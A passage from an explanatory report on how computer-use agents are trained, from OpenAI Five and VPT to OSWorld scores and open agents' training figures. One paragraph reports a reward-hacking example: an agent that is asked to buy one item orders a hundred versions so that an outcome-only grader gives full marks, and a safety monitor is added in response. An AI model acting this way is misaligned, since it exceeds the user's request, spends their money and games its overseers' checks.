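The agent received about 16,000 numbers and categories at each step, such as the position and health of every visible unit, instead of the picture on the screen. Drawing every frame would have taken many times more compute. Software filtered out unavailable actions, and hand-written rules handled some tasks, such as buying equipment.

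Rewards also came often. A win was worth 5 points, but the agent also earned 0.006 for each unit of gold and 2.25 for destroying an outer tower, and lost 1 each time one of its characters died. Two-thirds of the tower reward came gradually as the tower took damage, so even a clumsy attack could earn some reward.

Berner and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training an agent on wins and losses alone in a smaller run. It learned much more slowly but, to their surprise, eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on their rating scale, compared with about 100 for the program and 254 for the agent that beat the champions.

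Self-play probably explains why such a sparse reward was enough. In 80% of training games, the agent played against a copy of its current self. The two teams were equally strong and one had to win, so each result carried close to one bit of information, even when both played badly. An untrained agent filling in a booking form has no equally weak opponent and fails every time, so its reward carries no information.

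| What OpenAI Five had | What a web page offers |
|---|---|
| Structured inputs | The DOM, where the page has a usable one |
| Names of characters and items as codes from a fixed list | Text with an unlimited vocabulary |
| Rewards throughout the game | Partial credit only if someone writes a check for each page |
| An opponent that improves with the agent | No opponent |
| Thousands of simultaneous games that wait for the agent's action | Possible with synthetic pages or copies of sites, but not with live sites |

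Berner and colleagues suggest that their method can solve any two-team contest that software can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations. This bold claim doesn't cover tasks such as flight booking, which are not contests.

### How VPT got actions out of online video

Minecraft is closer to ordinary computer work. Players gather materials and turn them into increasingly advanced tools, which takes long sequences of actions and requires no opponent. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gave its agent the same controls as a person. The agent received an image of the screen 20 times a second and responded with key presses and mouse movements. To craft a tool, it had to open a menu and drag items into the right slots.

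Random exploration fails almost immediately with these controls. To get a log from a tree, the player has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. A policy that presses the button with a 50% chance at each step succeeds about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

There is a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but behavioural cloning can't use it directly because it shows the screen and not the player's key presses. The OpenAI team therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded both, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. FDM-1's labelling model later did the same.

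Inferring a player's action with an inverse dynamics model, which sees the later frames, is much easier than cloning, where the network must predict the action without them and so has to guess the player's intent. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundred times less data than a policy cloned from the same recordings. It got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

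The team then collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web and filtered out unsuitable footage, such as clips with a player's face in the corner. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours with actions, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to copy those actions. Training took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

Having contractors record 70,000 hours would have cost millions of dollars. In a later test, an inverse dynamics model trained on 100 hours of recordings, which cost about $2,000, produced labels that worked about as well as those from models trained on more. VPT got eleven times as many hours of demonstrations as CC-Net with a small fraction of the human work.

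Before any RL, the cloned policy could chop down trees and sometimes build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. The amount of video mattered a great deal. Smaller models that Baker and colleagues trained on up to 5,000 hours made no tables at all. Stone tools appeared only after training on the full 70,000 hours and further cloning on contractors' recordings. That model was also the largest, so its size may have helped.

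### The same RL from three starting points

In the RL stage, the agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. It earned partial credit for each item along the way, starting with the first log. Training ran for about 1.3 million episodes, or 14 billion frames (22 years of play). Baker and colleagues compared three starting points for a network with 248 million parameters.

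| Starting point | Reward after RL | What the agent learned to make |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost 0 | A few sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Cloned from the 70,000 hours | About 13 | Everything up to furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same, then cloned again from early-game videos | 25 | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

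People with the same goal and time limit got diamonds in 15% of episodes and diamond pickaxes in 12%.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the 2017 method would have worked with 100,000 times the compute. The agent that started from random weights took at least 14,000 times as many steps on its one task as the World of Bits agent took on any of its tasks. Its network was also far larger, so its RL compute was almost certainly more than 100,000 times greater. Even with rewards for partial progress, it couldn't reliably complete the first part of its task.

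The second row shows the same problem later in the task. The cloned policy had trained on videos of people smelting iron, but it was so unlikely to smelt iron itself that RL had no successes to reinforce. More cloning on early-game videos, the most relevant part of the original 70,000 hours, got the agent past this point. The improvement from 13 to 25 therefore required no new footage.

RL could also erase what the agent had learned from video. While the agent practised chopping trees, training changed the weights that later skills depended on, so the agent lost those skills before they had earned any reward. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy. Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and got no further than crafting tables.

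The pretrained agents used more total compute, because they had already been through a long stage of cloning. For the half-billion-parameter model, that stage processed about 150 billion frames counting repeats, 11 times as many as the RL stage. But 11 times as much random practice would barely help the agent without pretraining, because its odds of success are one in 10¹⁸.

Those odds assume that the agent tosses a coin at every step. A policy that pressed attack 95% of the time would hold it for 60 steps about once in 22 tries. So a habit of holding down buttons, or controls that held them down automatically, might have been enough for the untrained agent to get its first log without 70,000 hours of video.

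VPT is also partial evidence against Karpathy's view that the language model had to come first. Its cloned policy was not a language model, yet RL starting from that policy worked after RL from a random start had failed. However, the policy couldn't take instructions, and early attempts to steer it with video captions had only a weak effect. This is acceptable when every episode has the same goal, but an agent that books flights has to follow the user's choice of destination.

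### DreamerV3: diamonds without human data

The agent DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft starting from random weights, without human demonstrations or a curriculum. It trained for nine days on a single GPU. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) reports ten training runs, and the agent found at least one diamond in each.

DreamerV3 consists of three networks: a world model, a policy and a critic. The world model learns from the agent's own play to predict what follows each action, including the next observation and the reward. DreamerV3 uses the world model to predict sequences of about 15 steps, and trains the policy on these instead of directly on the game. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence ends.

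A sparse reward provides little information, but the world model has something to predict in every frame, so it can learn useful representations of trees and caves long before the agent earns anything for them. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by preventing either the reward signals or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the representations, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. In two other environments, larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less practice. Extra parameters can therefore be useful in RL from scratch if the network has more to learn from than the reward.

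But DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game than VPT did.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The screen | A 64-by-64-pixel image, plus exact counts of items and readings for health and hunger |
| Crafting | Dragging items between slots with the mouse | One action per item |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed, with the button held down | Faster than normal |
| Reward | Varied by item, with more for items near the end | 1 point for each of 12 items, once per episode, plus small adjustments for health |
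| Goal and time limit | Diamond pickaxe, 10 minutes | Diamond, 30 minutes |
| RL practice | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

Block breaking is the most important difference for random exploration. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., *Nature*, 2025) explained that a policy whose choices are partly random could not feasibly learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps, so Hafner and colleagues sped up block breaking. The software also held the jump key long enough to jump. Faster block breaking removed the obstacle that had stopped VPT's untrained agent, and this made a large difference even to older algorithms. In this version of Minecraft, PPO scored 5.1 from random weights and IMPALA, another standard method, scored 7.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3. Each item is worth one point, so PPO typically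 got about five items into the sequence.

The two experiments also differed in their observations and rewards, so the controls may not explain the whole gap between PPO's five items and the few sticks of VPT's untrained agent. Even so, the failure in VPT can't be treated as a general limit on RL from scratch, because it involved only one method with very fine-grained controls.

DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn a long task with few rewards and no human data, but it doesn't show that this is possible with only a mouse and keyboard. Its simplified controls resemble the element-level actions that Jia and colleagues used on web pages in 2019, which also let an agent learn without demonstrations. DreamerV3 also received its inventory as numbers, so it didn't have to read.

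A later version, Dreamer 4, returned to raw pixels, mouse and keyboard, but used human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it learned from about 2,500 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings, without practising in the real game. The agent first imitated the players, then improved through RL inside its world model. It got diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, far less often than VPT after RL. Its world model could learn how actions work from a small amount of labelled video and most of its other knowledge from unlabelled video. Training this way would be useful on desktops, where a mistake during real practice might delete a file.

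### From Minecraft to ordinary desktops

People also upload screen recordings of ordinary software, such as spreadsheet tutorials, so researchers can apply VPT's method to computer work. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used an inverse dynamics model to turn 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million labelled steps. Further pretraining on these steps raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, from 9.3% to 15.8%.

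*Watch and Learn* (2025) trained its inverse dynamics model on more than 600,000 transitions between web pages, for which software had recorded the actions. Putting the resulting demonstrations in the prompts of general-purpose models raised their OSWorld scores by up to 3 percentage points. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) combines the approaches of VPT and Dreamer. Its model learns to infer the action between two screenshots and to generate the screenshot that follows an action, such as one showing the list that drops down after a click, before it trains on demonstrations.

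These gains are much smaller than the jump from almost 0 to 13 in Minecraft. That isn't surprising, because VPT's baseline was a network with random weights, whereas the desktop projects added video to models that had already learned a great deal from text and images. The success rates of 9% and 16% also count only completed tasks, while Minecraft's reward gave credit for each item.

FDM-1 is a closer parallel to VPT, since it did not start from a language model either. Standard Intelligence had about 20 times as many hours of contractors' recordings as Baker and colleagues, and about 160 times as much video to label. The other big change was longer memory. VPT's policy had about six seconds of context, enough to chop a tree but not to compare fares on two websites, whereas FDM-1 compresses video enough to fit an hour and 40 minutes into a million tokens. Long context also helps with labelling,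 because a copy command may leave no visible trace until the user pastes the text minutes later.

The company tested FDM-1 on typing, two kinds of memory, mouse accuracy, operating interfaces and computer-aided design, with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. It also fine-tuned the model on less than an hour of driving data, recorded as a person steered a car with the arrow keys. FDM-1 began with 50% accuracy at choosing between left, right and no key, well above that of a version with the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video. This suggests it learned something general about control from the screen recordings, although predicting a driver's key presses is much easier than driving.

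Standard Intelligence reported neither an OSWorld score nor an RL stage for FDM-1. Its results therefore don't show whether, on a desktop, RL starting from a policy trained on screen recordings would work as well as it did in Minecraft, or how much better it would work than RL from random weights.

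## OpenAI's computer-use agents, 2025–2026

OpenAI's recent agents combine a large pretrained model, human demonstrations and RL on real software, which the earlier experiments mostly tested separately. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute or data went into any of these agents. Their results are much better documented than their training, which outsiders know about from interviews, launch announcements and system cards, the safety documents that OpenAI releases with its models.

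### From Operator to GPT-6.2 Astra

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, worked from screenshots of a web browser and could click, type and scroll. Two weeks later OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that reads web pages through a text-only browser and writes long reports. Chu, who worked on Operator, and Fulford, who worked on Deep Research, told Sequoia Capital that Operator could fill in forms but struggled with long articles, while Deep Research read quickly but couldn't fill in forms. A colleague who analysed what people asked Operator to do found that many requests needed both skills, such as researching a trip and then booking it.

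OpenAI's Deep Research and computer-use teams merged and released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Three or four researchers had worked on Deep Research for most of its development, and six to eight on computer use.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a general model with computer use as one of its main features. OpenAI's Aidan Clark called its training run the company's largest "by far" and the first to use more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). The GPU count alone isn't enough to estimate the training compute.

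OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so the new score is about 64.5%.

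### What the model learned before RL

Chu said the team had spent two or three years getting the model to the point where RL could start. By then it could reason about a page and understand its visual elements. Counting back from July 2025 puts the start of this work in 2022 or 2023.

Chu didn't say what the work consisted of, but OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes part of it. OpenAI used supervised learning to teach the model to read a screen and aim its clicks, then RL to teach it to reason, correct its errors and cope with unexpected events. The training data included demonstrations by human trainers. OpenAI therefore used the same two stages as World of Bits, copying people and then practising, but added pretraining before them.

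Test results from 2025 suggest why a general model needed this extra training. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the OSWorld team has checked. OpenAI's o3, a strong general reasoning model from 2025, completed 23.0% of the tasks by itself, while Operator's specialised model completed 31.3%. When researchers combined o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find the right place to click, the pair completed 51.0%.

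So o3 could apparently work out what to do in many tasks where it couldn't click the correct button. Pretraining had supplied the knowledge, and a network with about 7 billion parameters could provide the missing skill. Later models have largely acquired that skill themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

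### Tools and rewards

ChatGPT agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server. The machine has a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal for typing commands. All three share files, so the agent can download a spreadsheet in a browser and edit it from the terminal. To book the flight from Oslo to Rome, the agent could read the airlines' baggage rules in the text browser, choose the date in the visual browser, and add up the fares in the terminal.

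Typing commands makes the agent's job easier than its 2017 predecessor's, because one command can replace dozens of clicks. Some of the progress in OpenAI's products therefore comes from giving the agent alternatives to the mouse.

Edward Sun, who also worked on ChatGPT agent, said OpenAI trained it with the same RL technique as o1, its first reasoning model. The team wrote hard tasks that required the tools, and rewarded the model for completing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it which tool to use. Sun said that training works reliably on any task for which someone can judge the result, and that skills carry over between tasks as different as research, web browsing and making slides. OpenAI had hoped for this kind of transfer from Universe.

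The reward depends on the result, much as it did in World of Bits. But the newer model already completes some of the tasks when reinforcement learning starts, so it has successes to learn from.

Rewarding an agent for the result has a weakness that matters more outside a test page. Fulford gave the example of an agent that has to buy one thing and orders a hundred versions of it to make sure the user is satisfied. A grader that checks only whether the order includes the right item would give the agent full marks. OpenAI added safety training for ChatGPT agent and a separate monitor that stops it if something looks suspicious. The problem has since become smaller. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%.

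Even after all this training, ChatGPT agent was bad at choosing dates. Fulford called it "just the hardest task", and the team could not identify why. MiniWoB had included date pickers in 2017, and Jia and colleagues' small network had learned to use one in 2019 with the help of the DOM.

### How many machines

Two OpenAI researchers gave very different figures for the number of virtual machines used in training. Chu guessed "thousands", while Sun said "hundreds of thousands" ran at the same time. If an attempt takes half an hour, 2,000 machines allow 96,000 attempts a day and 200,000 allow 9.6 million. Sun was answering a question about the hardest part of training, so that figure may be more considered, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. Chu and Sun may also have been thinking of different stages of the work.

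The machines used the live internet, which Shi and colleagues had avoided by recording websites. Websites went down, the machines hit capacity limits, and training sometimes failed altogether. An agent that fails because a booking site is offline can get the same reward as one that clicked the wrong button, so unreliable sites also make the reward less informative.

Agents also need new tasks to practise on, which more machines don't supply. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* announced a partnership with Ironclad, which makes contract management software. The two companies turn contracting work into training tasks, so that models learn to apply a firm's business rules, carry out long workflows and check the result against the original request. OpenAI planned to work with a small number of such companies. It evidently still needed people who know a profession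 to help design the tasks, nine years after World of Bits hired crowdworkers to write questions about websites.

### Chu's 100,000 and Fulford's "minuscule"

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, recalled that World of Bits had tried to learn mouse paths by RL and that the problem had been "way too unbounded". Huang asked what had changed, and Chu said "I don't know the multiplier" before suggesting 100,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* ends the quotation at "in terms of compute", omitting that Chu also meant the data used in pretraining and RL.

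A few minutes earlier, Fulford had called the RL data minuscule, comparing it with another part of the training in 2025. This is consistent with Chu's statement that the data was 100,000 times larger, because Chu was comparing 2025 with 2017.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2017 agent trained on one unit of RL data with no pretraining, and the 2025 agent on 100 units of RL data and 100,000 units of pretraining data. The total grew about 100,000-fold, and RL data grew 100-fold even though it makes up only about a thousandth of the 2025 total.

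Fulford was also talking about data, and a small amount of RL data can require a lot of compute. For RL, people prepare tasks, each with some way to grade the result. The model generates the rest of its training data by attempting each task many times.

In another invented example, a model is given 10,000 tasks with descriptions of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total. If it attempts each task 1,000 times and each attempt takes 50,000 tokens, it produces 500 billion tokens. Patel put the pretraining of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, at 15 trillion tokens, which is 3 million times as much text as the task descriptions but only 30 times as much as the attempts.

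The gap narrows a little more when measured in compute, because the model has to generate each RL token before it can learn from it, which adds about a third to the compute per token. In this example, RL would use about 4% as much compute as pretraining, even though its written data is less than a millionth of the size.

Fulford attributed the small datasets to RL being "very data efficient". CC-Net had needed billions of frames of practice, so that efficiency presumably depends on the years of work that came before RL.

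### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld gives agents tasks to do in ordinary desktop programs and uses software to check whether they succeeded. When it came out in 2024, people completed about 72.4% of the tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic launched a test version of computer use with its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, which completed 14.9%, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026).

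The OSWorld team released the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. The table shows some of its results, taken from Yutori's copy, for models working by themselves.

| Date | Model | Developer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Operator's model | OpenAI | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 62.9% |
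| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 73.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | H Company | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% |

None of these models could write code to do the task or read the accessibility tree, the desktop equivalent of the DOM. They had to work from the screen alone, something CC-Net had done badly even on small web pages.

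In January 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator's model scored 38.1% on the original OSWorld. The lower figure in the table comes from the corrected tasks and the OSWorld team's own settings, so it doesn't mean the model got worse. The human figure comes from the original tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the corrected ones.

The exact date when models passed the human level means little. Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, just above the human level, while the official figure was 72.1%, just below it. Most models in the official table have only one run. H Company's model had two, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a difference of one or two points between models could easily be luck.

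The first system in the table to pass 72.4% was an agent from the company Simular, which reached 72.6% in December 2025. It used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, attempted each task ten times and chose the best attempt. With GPT-5 alone, Simular's agent had scored 62.6% with one attempt and 69.9% with ten, so the extra attempts added about 7 points without any change to the model.

Software around a model can add more than that. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 72.1% to 81.5% inside an agent made by the company Pointer, which also let the model write code. Another agent of this kind, from Intelligence Indeed, has the highest score in the official table, 90.2%. These gains need no additional training of the model, so the highest scores are a poor guide to what training has achieved.

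The official ranking of models working by themselves includes o3 and Operator's model but none of OpenAI's later models. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of scores from various sources, lists GPT-5.4 at 75% in May 2026, which is above the human figure, and GPT-5.2 at 8.6%. The two models can hardly differ that much, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in test settings.

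### More steps for the same model

The number of steps testers allow greatly affects some models' scores and barely affects others', as the OSWorld-Verified results for three models show.

| Model | Up to 15 steps | Up to 50 steps | Up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Operator's model | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Operator's model gained nothing from steps 51 to 100. Extra steps help an agent only if it is still making progress or can find and repair its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points between 15 and 100 steps, so it apparently did one or the other fairly often.

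Over the whole period, accuracy per step improved less than the scores suggest. If a task takes 20 steps, mistakes are independent and the agent can't correct them, completing 14.9% of tasks requires about 91% accuracy per step, and completing 86% requires about 99.2%. At 99.2% accuracy, an agent would complete only about 15% of tasks that take 250 steps. Long tasks are therefore difficult even for an agent that completes most short ones. OSWorld 2.0 was the next benchmark to test agents on long tasks.

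### OSWorld 2.0

On OSWorld 2.0, the partial score can be far higher than the strict score, which counts only tasks with every checkpoint met. If an agent meets 26 of the 27 checkpoints in a visa application but leaves out the passport number, it gets 96% for that task under partial scoring and zero under strict scoring.

Steel.dev, a tracker of agent benchmarks, records both scores where the testers published them, along with the settings. The table has a selection.

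| Model | Tester | Partial | Strict | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – | Offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.6% | – | Average of five runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 70.5% | – | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | – | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
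| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | Up to 500 steps |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own control software |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | Up to 500 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's authors | 49.5% | 13.0% | Up to 500 steps |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest scores, but Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that run. It isn't clear how much of its lead over GPT-6 Astra would remain on the same test. The best strict score without such changes is Meta's 32.0%.

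The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is better, because OpenAI's announcement includes a result for Claude on the same offline tasks, produced by the benchmark's developers. Claude scored 70.2%, 2.4 points below OpenAI's model. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran an older pair of models under the same step limit, and Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to have been close in the summer and autumn of 2026, with Google and Meta not far behind, so OpenAI was not the only company that knew how to make computer use work.

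Combining the two scores gives an estimate of how much of the failed tasks each agent completed. Muse Spark completed 32.0% of the tasks and averaged 66.9% of the checkpoints. If completed tasks count as 100%, it met about 51% of the checkpoints in the tasks it failed. For GPT-5.5 the same calculation gives 42%. So the newer model improved mainly by finishing more tasks, and when it fails it still tends to leave about half the work undone. These figures are averages, so some of the failures may have been a single missed checkpoint.

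More steps help here too, up to a point. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 20.3% to 39.8% and then 49.1%. GPT-5.5 already had 46.7% at 150 steps and rose only to 49.5%, while its strict score stayed at 13.0% throughout. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5.5 could combine several actions in one step and Claude could not. Combining actions raised Claude Opus 4.8's partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%.

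More reasoning can raise the partial score without raising the strict score. Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% with a medium amount of reasoning to 41.5% with the maximum, but its strict score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. That fall is from ten completed tasks to nine, out of 108, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The partial score apparently rose because the model did better on tasks that it still didn't finish.

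GPT-6 Astra was also faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of response times, Sol took about 75 minutes per task, nearly twice as long as Astra, and scored 65.7%. Both models are faster than people, but people finish the tasks more often.

Nearly all the scores from the second half of 2026 come from the companies that made the models. According to Yutori, the official OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard did not change from 25 June until at least early September. A new version of the benchmark, released in August, also changed the tasks and grading, so earlier and later results are hard to compare. Steel.dev has no result for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the record on this benchmark effectively ends in the autumn of 2026.

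### Forecasts and what happened

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) forecast in April 2025 that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. OpenAI's published figure at the time was Operator's 38%.

The forecast was about three months early by the most generous count and eight months early by the strictest. At the end of July 2025, the best model working by itself scored 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified, and the best agent with additional software scored 56.0%. A few days later, an agent that could also write code reached 60.8%. In October, Simular's agent became the first in the official table to pass 65%, with ten attempts per task. The first model in the table to pass 65% by itself was Claude Sonnet 4.6, in March 2026. A forecast of no change from Operator's level would have been much further off.

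In October 2025, by contrast, Karpathy told Patel that agents "can't do computer use", among other shortcomings, and that working through all of them would take about a decade. He based this estimate on his experience of 15 years of AI predictions and said that it "just feels like a decade".

This was already out of date for short desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified that month. Six months later a model by itself clearly exceeded the human figure, and ten months later Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. If Karpathy had meant only tasks this short, he would have overestimated the time needed by most of a decade.

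But his standard was more demanding. He was asking when a company would give work to an agent instead of an employee or an intern. He listed computer use alongside intelligence, the ability to handle different kinds of media, and continual learning, by which he meant that you can tell an agent something once and it will remember. A model with fixed weights starts each new job without what it learned on the last one, unless software gives it a record.

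By that standard, the evidence from late 2026 is closer to his view. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested those two models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee. Strict scores of around 30% on OSWorld 2.0 also suggest that an employer would have to check most long jobs.

It is too early to judge the ten-year forecast, which runs until 2035, but progress since October 2025 suggests that the computer-use part will take less time. Between June and August 2026, the best strict score without modified tasks or grading rose from about 21% to 32%, although the new version of the benchmark may account for some of the increase.

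Progress on continual learning is harder to measure. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when a long session exceeds the amount of text it can process at once, and search earlier parts of the session for a requirement or a test result. In 2025, ChatGPT agent used a simpler version, documenting its work as it went so that it could continue for up to an hour. Such notes let an agent remember a correction later in the same job, but they don't change its weights, so they only partly substitute for what Karpathy was asking for.

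## Open computer-use agents with published training figures, 2025–2026

Unlike OpenAI, several teams that release their models also publish training figures. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI. *UI-Mate* (Ding, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Tencent, and *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a group of Chinese universities and the retailer JD. All three teams started from a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of pretrained models that take in text and images.

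A smaller project isolates the effect of RL. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) applied RL to an existing agent, UI-TARS, using another model to judge success.

In the table, a dash means that the paper's main text gives no figure.

| | ScaleCUA | UI-Mate | CUA-Master | UI-TARS with a model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | UI-TARS |
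| Trajectories for supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 115,000 | None added |
| RL tasks | Nearly 3,000 | – | About 12,000 | 1,680 per operating system, plus tasks from three other datasets |
| Attempts per update | 256 | – | Up to 512 | – |
| Parallel environments | 600 | – | Over 2,000 | – |
| RL updates | Up to 1,000 | – | – | – |
| GPUs | 64 | – | 128 | – |
| GPU hours for RL | Up to 12,000 | – | – | – |
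| OSWorld score at the start | 41.8 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 28.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | – | – | Only in a chart | Does not apply |
| After RL | 68.7 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 43.2 |

The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The GPU hours for ScaleCUA are 1,000 updates multiplied by 672 seconds per update and 64 GPUs. The scores for UI-Mate and CUA-Master are on OSWorld-Verified.

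### How much each stage adds

Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much supervised fine-tuning and RL each contribute, using harder tests than OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, the partial score rose from 0.8 for their starting model to 36.9 for the finished agent. RL added about 15 points, so supervised fine-tuning must have added about 21. On Agents' Last Exam, the share of tasks completed rose from 1.3% to 25.0%, with RL again adding about 15 points and fine-tuning about 9.

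RL therefore mattered more, relative to fine-tuning, on the test where the agent completed fewer tasks. On simpler tasks, the gains from fine-tuning had nearly levelled off before RL began.

The starting models were already fairly good at using a computer. Alibaba announced Qwen3.5 as a model for "native multimodal agents", so it had probably trained the model on computer use before any of these teams trained it further. The gains in the table come from adding specialised training to such a model, so they are weak evidence of how much the same training would improve a plain language model.

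The starting scores are also less certain than the final ones. Ding and colleagues measured 52.5 for Qwen3.6-27B, but Yu and colleagues measured 61.4. Yu and colleagues' scores for the trained agents, 77.6 for UI-Mate and 69.8 for ScaleCUA, were much closer to the published ones. UI-Mate's training added 16 points by their measurements and 24.5 by its developers'. A model's score may depend more on the exact prompt and settings before this training than after it. If so, part of the reported gain comes from learning the test's format.

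The older open agents aren't a firm reference point either. Lv and colleagues list OpenCUA-72B at 44.9, while Yu and colleagues measured 59.3.

General-purpose models have caught up quickly. In the same tests, the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 81.2 on OSWorld-Verified and 36.5 on OSWorld 2.0, nearly matching CUA-Master, which is the same size. CUA-Master still scored much higher on WeaveBench, 43.9 to 14.1, where an agent can type commands as well as use the mouse, but its score fell to 6.6 without commands.

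### Where the trajectories come from

CC-Net's demonstrations came from paid crowdworkers, while Yu and colleagues started from instructional videos on YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili, covering more than 650 applications. A separate model split each video into tasks and inferred the clicks and typing. It then broke the tasks into small reusable operations, such as sorting a column or exporting a file, and combined these into new tasks with their own checkers.

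Next, an agent had to complete the new tasks in real software. Attempts at long tasks usually fail somewhere, and restarting wastes the steps that went well, so the team saved snapshots of the desktop along the way. When an attempt failed, the helper model found the first mistake, and the agent resumed from the last snapshot before it with a hint.

If an agent gets each stage of a four-stage task right 30% of the time, starting over after every failure takes about 123 attempts at the whole task on average (1 / 0.3⁴). Resuming from a snapshot saved after each stage takes about 13 attempts at single stages (4 / 0.3). On tasks with 40 operations across three applications, snapshots and hints raised the success rate from 14.6% to 49.8% with the same number of retries.

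The helper model performs much of this process, and a stronger helper produced larger gains. When the agent in training did the helper's job itself, it improved much less. The 128 GPUs in the table therefore don't represent all the compute behind CUA-Master, because some of its ability comes from the helper's training.

Tencent's team used human recordings too, because automated attempts favour tasks that agents can already do. It also put a lot of effort into realistic files. For office tasks, real documents were about six times larger than generated ones, and trajectories that used them averaged 58 steps instead of 39. Finding a customer's last payment, for example, is much harder in a real workbook with several sheets and merged headings than in a tidy table of twelve rows.

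### One update of ScaleCUA

ScaleCUA's RL stage repeats the same loop up to 1,000 times:

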